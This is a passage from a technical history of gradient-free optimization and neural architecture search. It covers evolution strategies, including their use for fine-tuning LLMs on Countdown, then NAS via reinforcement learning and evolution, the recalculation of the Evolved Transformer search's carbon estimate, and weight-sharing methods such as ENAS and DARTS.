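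$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F(\theta + \sigma \epsilon_i)\, \epsilon_i$$

Here $F$ is the score, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the size of the noise. Each $\epsilon_i$ is a list of independent standard normal numbers, one per weight.

The one-weight model from the start of this history shows how this works. Its loss is $2(w-3)^2$, the starting weight is 1 and the gradient there is −8. Let the score be minus the loss, with $\sigma = 0.5$, and suppose the two noise values are +1 and −1. The copies have weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and scores of −4.5 and −12.5. The estimate is

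$$\frac{(-4.5)(1) + (-12.5)(-1)}{2 \times 0.5} = 8.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 1.8, as it did under gradient descent. Other noise values give different estimates, such as 2.88 for the pair +0.6 and −0.6, but the average over many random pairs is 8. Salimans and colleagues used mirrored pairs to reduce the noise. They also replaced raw scores with ranks so that one outlier could not dominate an update.

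This method spreads its noise equally in all directions and keeps $\sigma$ fixed. CMA-ES, which Hansen and Ostermeier set out in 2001, adapts both the shape and the scale of its noise. It draws candidates from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and covariance $\sigma^2 C$. After each generation it moves $m$ towards the best candidates. It increases the step size $\sigma$ if recent moves pointed the same way and reduces it if they cancelled out. It also stretches $C$ along directions that have led to good candidates. If good scores lie along a narrow diagonal ridge, CMA-ES soon draws most of its candidates along that ridge. But $C$ has about $d^2/2$ separate entries for $d$ weights, or 8 trillion for a network with 4 million weights, so the full method is practical only for much smaller problems.

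### Atari games and a walking robot

Salimans and colleagues, then at OpenAI, showed that evolution strategies could use far more machines at once than the reinforcement learning methods of the time. In ordinary distributed training, machines exchange gradients, which contain one number per weight. With evolution strategies, each machine can regenerate the others' noise from shared random seeds, so it sends only its score. Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

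Training on 51 Atari games took about an hour per game on 720 cores. Evolution strategies finished with higher scores than A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on 23 games and lower scores on 28. They needed 3 to 10 times as much game data to match A3C on most games, but roughly a third of the computation for the same amount of data. To match another algorithm, TRPO, on simulated robots, they needed 0.3 times as much data as TRPO for a swimmer and nearly 8 times as much for a two-legged walker, with other robots in between.

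The results also depended on changes to the networks. With DeepMind's usual Atari network, random changes to the weights often produced players that pressed the same button whatever was on the screen. Adding a form of normalization fixed this by making the networks more sensitive to their input.

Evolution strategies still estimate a gradient, but the plain genetic algorithm in *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) does not. In each generation, it picked parents from the best of about 1,000 networks and copied them with random noise added to the weights, without combining parents. It also kept the single best network unchanged. The networks had over 4 million weights, and many researchers had assumed that a method this simple would fail at that size.

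Across 13 Atari games, the genetic algorithm, evolution strategies and the reinforcement learning algorithm DQN each had the best score on three, and A3C had the best score on four. The genetic algorithm trained in about four hours on a desktop with 4 graphics processors and 48 processor cores, or in an hour on 720 cores. DQN took 7 to 10 days, though it used a fifth as many game frames. The scores for the other methods came from earlier papers, and A3C was tested with a different procedure, so small differences in score mean little.

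Such and colleagues also ran random search with about the same number of frames. It beat DQN on three games, evolution strategies on three and A3C on six. In *Frostbite*, one randomly drawn network had a median score of 3,170 over 200 tests, against 797 for DQN. Some of these games were evidently much easier than they had seemed from the reinforcement learning algorithms' weak scores. The genetic algorithm still beat random search on all 13 games, significantly so on nine, so selection did contribute. On the humanoid walking task, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as evolution strategies and did slightly worse.

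### Why supervised learning kept gradient descent

When the training data include the right answers, backpropagation can compute the slope of the loss for every weight at once by working backwards through the layers. Salimans and colleagues estimate that leaving it out saves two thirds of the computation, which implies that backpropagation takes about as much computation as two extra runs of the network. Running a mirrored pair of noisy copies takes about the same amount but measures the slope in only one random direction.

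When the score is roughly linear near the current weights, the random error in a gradient estimate from $n$ pairs is about $\sqrt{d/n}$ times as large as the gradient, where $d$ is the number of weights. With 4 million weights and 1,000 pairs, the error is about 63 times as large. Averaging over many small steps removes much of the error, but uses a great deal of computation to estimate a gradient that backpropagation provides with little extra computation.

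The difficulty of the optimization depends, though, on how many directions in weight space affect the score, which can be fewer than the number of weights. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which every input appears twice. It has twice as many weights but is no harder to fit, and evolution strategies behave the same on it once the noise and learning rate are halved. In their Atari experiments, larger networks did slightly better.

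The comparison between evolution strategies and gradient-based methods is closer in reinforcement learning, because backpropagation cannot pass through the game or physics simulator. Policy gradient methods such as A3C estimate the gradient by choosing actions partly at random and making the successful ones more likely. Every action adds noise, so the variance of the estimate grows roughly in proportion to the length of the episode. Evolution strategies add noise once, to the weights, so their variance does not grow with episode length. Reinforcement learning algorithms can limit this growth by discounting distant rewards, but this biases the estimate when actions have lasting effects.

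Evolution therefore kept an advantage on long tasks that give a reward only at the end, and when many cheap machines were available. It also works on networks without a useful gradient. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies it to networks whose units send all-or-nothing pulses.

### Fine-tuning language models

Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a pretrained language model's reasoning, rewarding the model when its final answer is correct. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward comes only at the end of a long text. Evolution strategies should suit this kind of problem, but they looked hopeless for models with billions of weights.

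Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried it anyway in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, with just 30 noisy copies per step. The main task was Countdown, where the goal is to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. All methods used the same number of training evaluations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Before training | Best of PPO and GRPO | Evolution strategies |
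|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

In a second experiment, which rewarded short answers, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced brief strings of nonsense unless a penalty kept them close to their original behaviour. Models trained with evolution strategies never did this in the reported runs, even without a penalty.

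A later comparison did not reproduce evolution strategies' large lead on Countdown. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran Qiu's evolution code against a different implementation of GRPO, on two small models and four tasks. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. On Countdown with the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, GRPO reached 56.4% and evolution strategies 53.0%, whereas Qiu's team had reported 14.8% and 37.3%. Both scores were higher than in Qiu's report, so the set-ups must have differed in more than one way, but most of the reversal comes from a much stronger GRPO baseline. Most gaps were no more than 3 or 4 points, but on Countdown with Llama, GRPO led by 37.6% to 15.2%.

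Abdi and colleagues also found that evolution strategies damaged other abilities. As the Qwen model trained on Countdown, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell by about 10% from its best level, while under GRPO it stayed stable. The total change to the weights was about a thousand times larger than with GRPO, which left about 95% of them almost unchanged. A large change is expected when each update is estimated from 30 copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights, because nearly all of the update is random error. This error does little harm on Countdown if most directions of change in the weights do not affect the score there, but some of those directions may affect other tasks. The evidence covers only one model and one older ability. Much of the damage came after about 200 steps, when Countdown accuracy had almost stopped rising, so stopping earlier would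 have avoided part of it.

Using many more copies would reduce the random error, but each copy normally needs its own full set of noise and its own pass through the large weight matrices. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, cut this cost with a method called EGGROLL. For a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, it builds the noise from two thin matrices:

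$$E = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}} A B^\top, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times r}, \; B \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times r}$$

The rank $r$ can be as low as 1, in which case a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 random numbers per copy instead of 16.8 million. All the copies can share the multiplication by the original weights, and each adds a small correction. For a billion-weight model with many copies, this made training about a hundred times faster. Although each copy's noise is limited to rank $r$, the sum over many copies is not. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that at a width of 4,096 low-rank noise adds only about 0.1% to the sampling variance, if the score is roughly linear near the current weights. Their own variant tests each direction once instead of also testing its opposite. Given equal time, on models of up to 14 billion weights, it did significantly better than EGGROLL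 in 11 of 14 settings and significantly worse in none.

On Countdown, EGGROLL brought RWKV-7, a 1.5-billion-weight model, to 35%, while GRPO reached 23% with the same GPU and time. RWKV-7 is a recurrent network that needs little memory per answer, so EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, while GRPO could generate only 64. On Qwen transformers, the two methods performed about equally. EGGROLL also raised a 14-billion-weight RWKV model from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. GRPO needed too much memory to be tested on that model.

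Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to pretrain a small language model, the kind of task on which gradient descent has the greatest advantage. The model was a recurrent network that used only 8-bit integers, which makes ordinary backpropagation awkward. With just over a million copies per step, it reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by plain gradient descent with the same batch size. However, the EGGROLL run used about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the transformer was trained without Adam, the optimizer developers normally use for such models.

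## Architecture search with reinforcement learning and evolution, and the dispute over its carbon footprint

By 2016 researchers had spent years refining architectures for image classification by hand. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained one neural network to design others. Both researchers worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, which also ran the other searches in this section.

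### A network that designs networks

The designing network, or controller, is a small LSTM that outputs an architecture as a sequence of tokens, each chosen from a short list. For each convolutional layer in turn, it picks a filter height and a filter width, each from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. Each choice is an input to the next step, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. The controller also chooses which earlier layers feed into each new layer. A GPU then trains the resulting network for 50 epochs and measures its accuracy on 5,000 validation images.

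Backpropagation cannot carry this accuracy back to the controller, because the tokens are discrete choices. Zoph and Le therefore treated the tokens as actions and the accuracy as a reward, and updated the controller with REINFORCE, a policy gradient method from 1992:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_{t-1}, \ldots, a_1; \theta)\,(R_k - b)$$

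Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\theta$ stands for the controller's weights, $m$ is the number of architectures in a batch, $a_t$ is the token at step $t$ of $T$, and $R_k$ is the reward of architecture $k$. The baseline $b$ is a moving average of earlier accuracies.

Suppose one token decides between filter widths of 3 and 5, and the controller gives each a probability of 50%. It draws 3, and the network reaches an accuracy of 94% when the baseline, the moving average, is 90%. With a learning rate of 1 applied directly to the scores behind the two probabilities, the probability of a 3 rises to 51%. If the network had reached only 86%, the probability would have fallen to 49%. Without the baseline, it would have risen in both cases, to 72% and 70%, and the controller would have needed many more samples to tell good choices from bad ones. Even with the baseline, the search needs thousands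 of networks, because every token in an architecture gets the same credit whether or not it helped.

On CIFAR-10, 800 GPUs trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time. Zoph and Le took the network with the best validation accuracy, tuned its learning rate and three other settings by grid search, and trained it fully. They ran several versions of the search, and the table compares some of the results with the best hand-designed networks of the time. DenseNets are convolutional networks in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers.

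| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, hand-made | 36.5 million | 4.17% |
| DenseNet, hand-made | 7.0 million | 4.10% |
| DenseNet, hand-made | 27.2 million | 3.74% |
| DenseNet-BC, hand-made | 25.6 million | 3.46% |
| Searched, 15 layers | 4.2 million | 5.50% |
| Searched, 39 layers | 7.1 million | 4.47% |
| Searched, 39 layers, wider | 37.4 million | 3.65% |

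The paper's main result is the 3.65% error rate in the last row. That network misclassified nine fewer of the 10,000 test images than the DenseNet at 3.74%, but more than the newer DenseNet-BC. Zoph and Le had also added 40 filters to every layer after the search. The controller's original design, with 7.1 million parameters, made more errors than a DenseNet of about the same size. The search did find useful skip connections. When Zoph and Le removed all of them from the 15-layer network, its error rose from 5.50% to 7.97%.

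The result on Penn Treebank was stronger. The controller designed a recurrent cell, the formula that updates a recurrent network's state at each word. Zoph and Le fixed the formula's outline as a tree with eight pairs of inputs and a separate memory like that of an LSTM. The controller chose whether to add or multiply values at each node and which function to apply afterwards. This gives about $6 \times 10^{16}$ possible cells, of which the search tried 15,000. The best network reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier network, but it had 54 million parameters and the earlier one had 24 million. With 25 million parameters, the searched cell reached 64.0, so a little over half of the gain remained at nearly equal size. Zoph and Le also put the cell into Google's translation system, which engineers had tuned for LSTMs, and BLEU rose by 0.5 without retuning.

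### The cell

A search that trains thousands of networks took too much computation to run directly on ImageNet. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) searched on CIFAR-10 for a small block of layers, called a cell, and built larger networks for ImageNet by stacking copies of it, each with its own weights. They trained the ImageNet networks from scratch, reusing only the cell's structure from CIFAR-10.

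A cell receives the outputs of the previous two cells and consists of five steps. In each step the controller makes five choices: two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and a way to combine the results. For example, the first step might apply a 3-by-3 convolution to one input, average the other over 3-by-3 patches, and add the two. The result becomes a possible input for later steps. The cell's output joins all results that no later step has used. The controller designs two cells, a normal cell that preserves the size of the image and a reduction cell that halves its height and width, so an architecture takes 50 choices.

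The search trained 20,000 small networks for 20 epochs each. Zoph and colleagues then trained the best 250 fully and chose among them. On ImageNet, the largest network built from the winning cell, NASNet-A, reached 82.7% accuracy. The best published hand-made network had reached 81.5%. SENet, a hand-made network then unpublished, also reached 82.7% but needed 42.3 billion multiply-add operations per image, against NASNet-A's 23.8 billion. A small version for mobile phones reached 74.0%, compared with 70.9% for the best hand-made network that needed a similar amount of computation.

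On CIFAR-10, whether NASNet-A beat the hand-designed network Shake-Shake, which was about the same size, depended on cutout, a training technique that blanks out a random square in each image. With cutout, NASNet-A had an error of 2.40% and Shake-Shake 2.56%. Without it, Shake-Shake had the lower error, 2.86% to NASNet-A's 2.97%. Cutout reduced NASNet-A's error by 0.57 points, more than three times its 0.16-point lead over Shake-Shake.

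People designed much of a NASNet by hand. The idea of repeating a block came from hand-designed networks such as Inception and ResNet. Zoph and colleagues chose to use two types of cell, decided how to stack them, made each cell take input from the previous two, and doubled the number of filters whenever the image shrank. They set the number of cells and filters by hand for each dataset. They also chose the 13 operations from those common in published networks, and used preliminary experiments to settle details such as applying each separable convolution (a kind that needs less computation) twice in a row.

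Random search did fairly well in this space, which Zoph and colleagues took as a sign that the space was well constructed. After 20 epochs of training, the best network from reinforcement learning was just over one percentage point more accurate than the best from random search. This comparison used the search's proxy evaluation, before the networks were enlarged or fully trained.

### Evolution from a single layer

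Real, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, gave the search much less to start with. Every network in the first generation had a single layer and no convolutions. The population held 1,000 networks, and 250 machines worked on it independently. Each machine repeatedly picked two networks at random, deleted the less accurate one, and copied the other with one random change. Possible changes included inserting or removing a convolution, adding a skip connection, and altering the learning rate. Real's team chose these changes to resemble what a human designer might try.

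The copy then trained briefly and joined the population. As in population-based training, it inherited its parent's weights, but only where the shapes still matched. This inheritance meant that the search ended with a fully trained network. Without it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached only 92.2% in the same time.

Over five runs, the average accuracy was 94.1%, and the network with the best validation score reached 94.6% on the test set. That beat the original ResNet's 93.4%, but the best DenseNet had reached 96.7%. The search space also contained a hand-designed Wide ResNet with 96.0% accuracy, so the search had missed at least one much better network. Some evolved networks applied two convolutions in a row with no nonlinear function between them, although a single linear operation could compute the same result.

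As a control, Real and colleagues turned off selection, so that machines deleted and copied networks at random. Accuracy reached 87.3% in the same time on the same hardware. The gap between this result and evolution's overstates what selection contributed per unit of computation, because the random networks were mostly tiny. The machines spent most of their time on set-up and performed about 450 times fewer training operations than in an evolution run.

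### Regularized evolution and a controlled comparison

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) applied evolution to NASNet's search space in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*. Their method keeps a population of 100 architectures. At each step, it draws 25 at random, copies the most accurate, and changes one operation or one connection in one of the copy's cells. It then trains the new network from scratch, adds it to the population, and removes the oldest network, regardless of accuracy.

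"Regularized" refers to removing the oldest network. Training is noisy, and an ordinary architecture sometimes gets a high score by luck. If the method removed the worst network instead, one with a lucky score could stay for the whole search and fill the population with its descendants. With removal by age, every network leaves after 100 steps. The most accurate network has a 22% chance of being in each draw of 25 ($1 - 0.99^{25}$), so it has about 22 offspring in that time if it stays on top. An architecture can last longer only if it is passed on and scores well again when retrained. In smaller experiments, removal by age usually gave better results than removal by accuracy. It also did better on an artificial problem whose only difficulty was noise, which supports this explanation.

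Earlier searches were hard to compare because each used its own search space and training code. Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search in the same space with the same code. They ran each method five times on CIFAR-10, with 20,000 networks per run. Beforehand, they tried five settings for evolution and eight learning rates for the reinforcement learning controller. The NASNet team had already tuned the controller's other settings.

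Evolution improved fastest at first, reaching half of its final accuracy in about half the time that reinforcement learning took. By the end, the two were about equally accurate, and both beat random search. Real's team then enlarged the best networks from each run and trained them fully. The evolved networks were still more accurate than those from random search that used a similar amount of computation, and they were about as accurate as those from reinforcement learning but needed less computation to run. With five runs per method, the comparison provided far better evidence than the field had before, though it covered one search space and mostly one dataset.

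The best evolved network, AmoebaNet-A, scored 82.8% on ImageNet, against 82.7% for a NASNet-A of about the same size. A larger version of AmoebaNet-A, with 469 million parameters, set a record of 83.9% but needed more than four times as many operations per image. Real's team did not test a NASNet-A enlarged to the same size, so the record does not show that evolution had found a better cell.

### What the searches cost

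| Search | Hardware and time | Networks trained | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2016 | 800 K40 GPUs, 28 days | 12,800 | 22,400 |
| NASNet, 2017 | 450 to 500 P100 GPUs, 4 days | 20,000 | 1,800 to 2,000 |
| Large-scale evolution, 2017, one run | 250 machines, "a few days" | Not reported | Not reported |
| Regularized evolution, 2018, one run | 450 K40 GPUs, about 7 days | 20,000 | 3,150 |

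The compute used in Zoph and Le's search is uncertain because their paper gives no duration. The 28 days come from the NASNet paper, while White and colleagues give two weeks, which would halve the total to 11,200 GPU-days. A footnote in the NASNet paper labels its totals as GPU-hours, but 800 GPUs for 28 days is 22,400 GPU-days. The paper gives 500 GPUs for its own search in the main text and 450 in the appendix. *SNAS* (2018), which presents a search method that needs less compute, lists NASNet at 1,800 GPU-days, which is consistent with 450 GPUs.

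GPU-days on different chips are not equivalent, and the P100 is faster than the K40. But most of the reduction in GPU-days after 2016 came from using less computation to evaluate each network. Even on K40s, regularized evolution used about 4 GPU-hours per network, compared with 42 in the 2016 search (22,400 GPU-days for 12,800 networks). The GPU-day totals are for single searches. The 15 runs in the controlled comparison would have taken about 47,000 GPU-days, or 129 years on one GPU, not counting the earlier tuning.

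Designing a network by hand also takes a lot of computation, which researchers rarely report. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) examined the logs of a language-processing model that Strubell and others had developed the year before. Over six months, the project ran 4,789 training jobs and used 9,998 GPU-days, about five times as much as NASNet's search, though on older GPUs.

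### How one search came to 626,155 pounds of CO₂

The same paper made a famous estimate of the emissions from an architecture search. In that search, published in 2019, Google researchers used evolution to find the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the transformer for translation. They tried about 15,000 candidates and stopped training most of them early. The search took 979 million training steps in total.

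Strubell and colleagues did not have access to Google's energy data, so they estimated what the search would have used on ordinary GPUs. The large version of the original transformer takes 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight P100 GPUs. At that speed, 979 million steps take

$$\frac{979{,}000{,}000}{300{,}000} \times 84 \approx 274{,}120 \text{ hours}.$$

The eight GPUs and their host computer draw 1,515 watts. Data centres used on average 1.58 times as much energy as their computers alone, because of cooling and other overheads. With this included, the estimate comes to 656,347 kilowatt-hours. At the American average of 0.954 pounds of emissions per kilowatt-hour, that is 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes, of CO₂ equivalent (a unit that includes other greenhouse gases). Strubell and colleagues compared this with the lifetime emissions of an average car, including fuel, which are 126,000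 pounds, or about a fifth as much.

Two years later, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) recalculated the figure in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. Nearly all of them worked at Google, and they included everyone who had run the search. Their main correction was that the search had saved computation by training a smaller transformer, which takes 12 hours per 100,000 steps instead of 28, a factor of 2.33. It had also used batches an eighth as large, which fit on one GPU instead of eight. Together, these differences made the original estimate 18.7 times too high.

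The remaining corrections replace the assumed equipment with what Google used. The search ran on TPU v2 chips, Google's own processors for machine learning, in a data centre in Georgia with low overheads. The table shows the revised calculation.

| | Strubell's estimate | Corrected network and batch size | Google's actual equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 2,192,960 (P100) | 117,480 (P100) | 32,633 (TPU v2) |
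| Watts per chip, with its share of the computer | 189 | 189 | 208 |
| Data-centre overhead | × 1.58 | × 1.58 | × 1.10 |
| Energy, megawatt-hours | 656 | 35 | 7.5 |
| Kilograms of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.431 |
| Emissions, tonnes | 284 | 15.2 | 3.2 |
| Emissions, pounds | 626,155 | 33,544 | 7,096 |

Dividing the first column's emissions by the last gives the factor of 88 that Patterson and colleagues report. Only the first step, a factor of 18.7, corrects a mistake. The second, a factor of about 4.7, reflects a difference in what the two teams set out to find. Strubell's team wanted to estimate what such a search would emit on common GPUs in an average American data centre, and the corrected answer is about 15 tonnes. Patterson's team measured what this search had emitted at Google, which was 3.2 tonnes. Clean electricity does not explain the difference, because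 the Georgia data centre's power was about as carbon-intensive as the American average.

The middle column may be a little low. Patterson's team measured an average of 271 watts per GPU on P100 systems instead of 189, which would raise the 15 tonnes to about 22. The last column depends on Google's internal measurements, which outsiders cannot check. The correction for network and batch size is easier to verify because it uses the published description of the search, although Patterson's team concede that the details were scattered across several subsections.

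Strubell's paper gives the correct TPU time for the search, about 32,600 TPU-hours. That figure is based on the speed of the smaller transformer, while the GPU estimate uses the speed of the larger one. The paper gives no emissions for the TPUs because Google had not published their power consumption. The cloud prices were $44,000 to $147,000 on TPUs and $0.9 million to $3.2 million on GPUs, so the paper's two estimates for the same search already differed widely.

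### One search is not one training run

Others then repeated the figure as the emissions from training a single model. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes papers that took the Evolved Transformer to need more than two million GPU-hours and produce five cars' worth of emissions every time someone trained it. The layout of Strubell's summary table made this mistake easy. It lists the 626,155 pounds under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", in a row for the transformer "w/ neural architecture search". The row above gives the emissions from training the large transformer once, 192 pounds.

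Once a search has found an architecture, anyone can train it without repeating the search. According to the 2022 paper, training a medium-sized Evolved Transformer takes 120 TPU-hours, costs $40 and emits 2.4 kilograms. The misquoted 284 tonnes is about 120,000 times as much.

A difference in accounting inflates that factor. The 2.4-kilogram figure assumes training in Google's Iowa data centre and subtracts the clean electricity Google bought for it. Without that subtraction, the 2021 paper gives 14.3 kilograms, and the misquoted figure is about 20,000 times too high. Energy use is a fairer way to compare searching with training. The search used about 7,500 kilowatt-hours, as much as 250 training runs at 30 kilowatt-hours each.

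Whether a search saves energy overall depends on what people train afterwards. The large original transformer needs 40 kilowatt-hours to reach the same accuracy on the same chips, so each Evolved Transformer saves 10, and about 750 training runs of that size offset the energy used by the search. Much larger models can offset it in fewer runs. Google used the architecture in Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, and the 2021 paper estimates that this saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search had emitted. The estimate assumes that Google would otherwise have trained an ordinary transformer to the same quality, and that the efficiency gain seen in translation carried over to a much larger chatbot.

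## Weight sharing and differentiable search

The early searches used nearly all their computation to train networks that the researchers then threw away. Weight sharing instead trains one large network, called a supernet, that contains every candidate architecture. To score a candidate, the search switches off the parts of the supernet that the candidate does not use and measures accuracy on validation images, which takes seconds.

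Suppose a network has 12 layers and each layer can use one of six operations. There are $6^{12}$, or about 2.2 billion, possible networks, but the supernet needs only 72 operations. Each extra layer multiplies the number of possible networks by six and adds six operations to the supernet.

Weights shared by billions of networks fit none of them perfectly, so candidates score lower than they would if trained alone. As with any proxy evaluation, only the ranking has to be right, because the search retrains the top candidate from scratch. Weight sharing therefore assumes that candidates rank the same under shared weights as they would if each were trained alone.

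The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau. It counts the pairs of architectures that two rankings put in the same order, $N_c$, and the pairs they put in opposite orders, $N_d$:

$$\tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{\frac{1}{2}n(n-1)}$$

A $\tau$ of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings. Suppose the supernet ranks four architectures A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the true order is B, A, D, C. The rankings differ on two of the six pairs (A and B, C and D) and match on the other four, so $\tau = (4-2)/6 = 1/3$. The search would return A, although B is better.

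### ENAS

Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, kept Zoph and Le's controller but had all its candidate architectures share weights. Their method, ENAS, alternates between training the shared weights and training the controller. While the controller is fixed, it samples an architecture for each batch of training images, and gradient descent updates only the weights that this architecture uses. After a full pass through the training data, the shared weights are fixed and REINFORCE updates the controller, typically for 2,000 steps, with accuracy on a batch of validation images as the reward. After the search, ENAS samples several architectures from the controller, scores each on one validation batch and retrains only the best.

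A search for cells on CIFAR-10 took 0.45 days on one GPU. NASNet's search used 1,800 GPU-days, about 4,000 times as much GPU time, though on a different chip. The resulting network had an error of 2.89% with cutout, compared with 2.65% for a slightly smaller NASNet-A.

### One-shot models

Bender, Kindermans and colleagues (2018) dropped the controller in *Understanding and Simplifying One-Shot Architecture Search*. They trained a supernet once, drew about 20,000 architectures from it at random and scored each in about 15 seconds, or 80 GPU-hours in all.

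Operations trained side by side adapt to each other, so removing even an unimportant one can ruin the predictions. Bender's team therefore switched off random operations during training. An operation with $k$ inputs loses each input with probability $r^{1/k}$, so the chance of losing all of them is always $r$. With $r = 0.05$, an operation with two inputs loses each one 22% of the time, and an operation with seven loses each one 65% of the time. The rate needed careful tuning because most architectures scored very badly when it was too low, and the scores fell close together when it was too high.

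To check the ranking, Bender and colleagues retrained architectures from across the range of scores for about 28 epochs each. Accuracies ran from 30% to 90% with shared weights but only from 92.0% to 94.5% when the architectures were trained alone, and the order was nearly the same. The researchers think the supernet comes to rely on its most useful operations, so removing one sharply lowers its accuracy, while a network trained without that operation learns to compensate for its absence.

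Good candidates differed little in accuracy. Architectures that scored above 90% in the supernet averaged 94.4% when trained alone, and those that scored between 80% and 85% averaged 94.1%. After full training, ten of the top 100 architectures were 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points more accurate than ten random ones, but they had 1.6 times as many parameters. Size does not explain the whole gain, because a search for small, high-scoring architectures found networks about as accurate as the top ones and smaller than the random ones.

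### DARTS

ENAS and one-shot models still score separate architectures one at a time. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, made the choice of architecture continuous, so that gradient descent could make it. A DARTS cell is a graph in which each edge carries data from an earlier node to a later one. Each edge has eight candidate operations, including a "zero" operation that stands for no connection. During the search, every edge applies all eight and takes a weighted average:

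$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}\, o(x)$$

Each operation on each edge has its own adjustable number $\alpha_o$. If an edge had just three operations, with values of 1, 0 and −1, their weights in the mixture would be 67%, 24% and 9%.

The objective is the two-level problem from the start of this history, with $\alpha$ in place of the configuration $c$: minimize $L_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha)$, where $w^*(\alpha)$ stands for the weights with the lowest training loss. Following the gradient of this objective exactly would require training the supernet to the end after every change to $\alpha$. DARTS takes a single training step of size $\xi$ instead and uses the resulting weights, $w' = w - \xi \nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha)$, in place of $w^*(\alpha)$. By the chain rule, the gradient is then

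$$\nabla_\alpha L_{\text{val}}(w', \alpha) - \xi\, \nabla^2_{\alpha,w} L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha)\, \nabla_{w'} L_{\text{val}}(w', \alpha).$$

The first term measures the effect of changing $\alpha$ while the weights stay fixed. The second accounts for how a change in $\alpha$ would alter the weights that training produces. It contains a very large matrix of second derivatives. To avoid computing this matrix, DARTS takes the gradient of the training loss with respect to $\alpha$ at two slightly different sets of weights and uses the difference to approximate the second term. A faster "first-order" version sets $\xi$ to 0, which removes the second term.

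A toy problem from the paper shows the effect of the second term. Let $\alpha$ and $w$ be single numbers, with a training loss of $(w-\alpha)^2$ and a validation loss of $\alpha w - 2\alpha + 1$. Full training gives $w = \alpha$, so the validation loss becomes $(\alpha-1)^2$ and the best $\alpha$ is 1. The search starts at $\alpha = 2$ and $w = -2$, where the true gradient is 2, so $\alpha$ should fall. The first-order gradient is $w - 2 = -4$, which pushes $\alpha$ up. With $\xi = 0.5$, one training step happens to reach the best weight, and the gradient is exactly 2. With $\xi = 0.1$, the gradient is −2.8, still the wrong sign. Given small enough updates, the first-order version settles at $\alpha = 2$, with a validation loss of 1 instead of 0.

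After the search, DARTS reduces the mixture to an ordinary network. It keeps the strongest operation on each edge, excluding the zero operation, then keeps the two strongest edges into each node. The resulting cell goes into a larger network, which trains from scratch.

| Search | GPU-days | Parameters | CIFAR-10 error, with cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | 1,800 to 2,000 | 3.3 million | 2.65% |
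| AmoebaNet-B (regularized evolution) | 3,150 | 2.8 million | 2.55% |
| ENAS | 0.45 | 4.6 million | 2.89% |
| DARTS, first-order | 1.5 | 3.3 million | 3.00% |
| DARTS, second-order | 4 | 3.3 million | 2.76% |

Each GPU-day figure for DARTS covers four searches. Choosing the best of the four cells took another GPU-day, and training the final network took 1.5 GPU-days. Keeping the two levels separate lowered the error. When Liu and colleagues instead fitted $\alpha$ and $w$ together on all the data, the error was 3.56% or 4.16%, depending on how they updated the two.

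On Penn Treebank, DARTS found a recurrent cell with a perplexity of 55.7 in one GPU-day. ENAS had reported 55.8, but Liu's team got 58.6 when they trained the ENAS cell in their own set-up and 63.1 when they used the released ENAS code.

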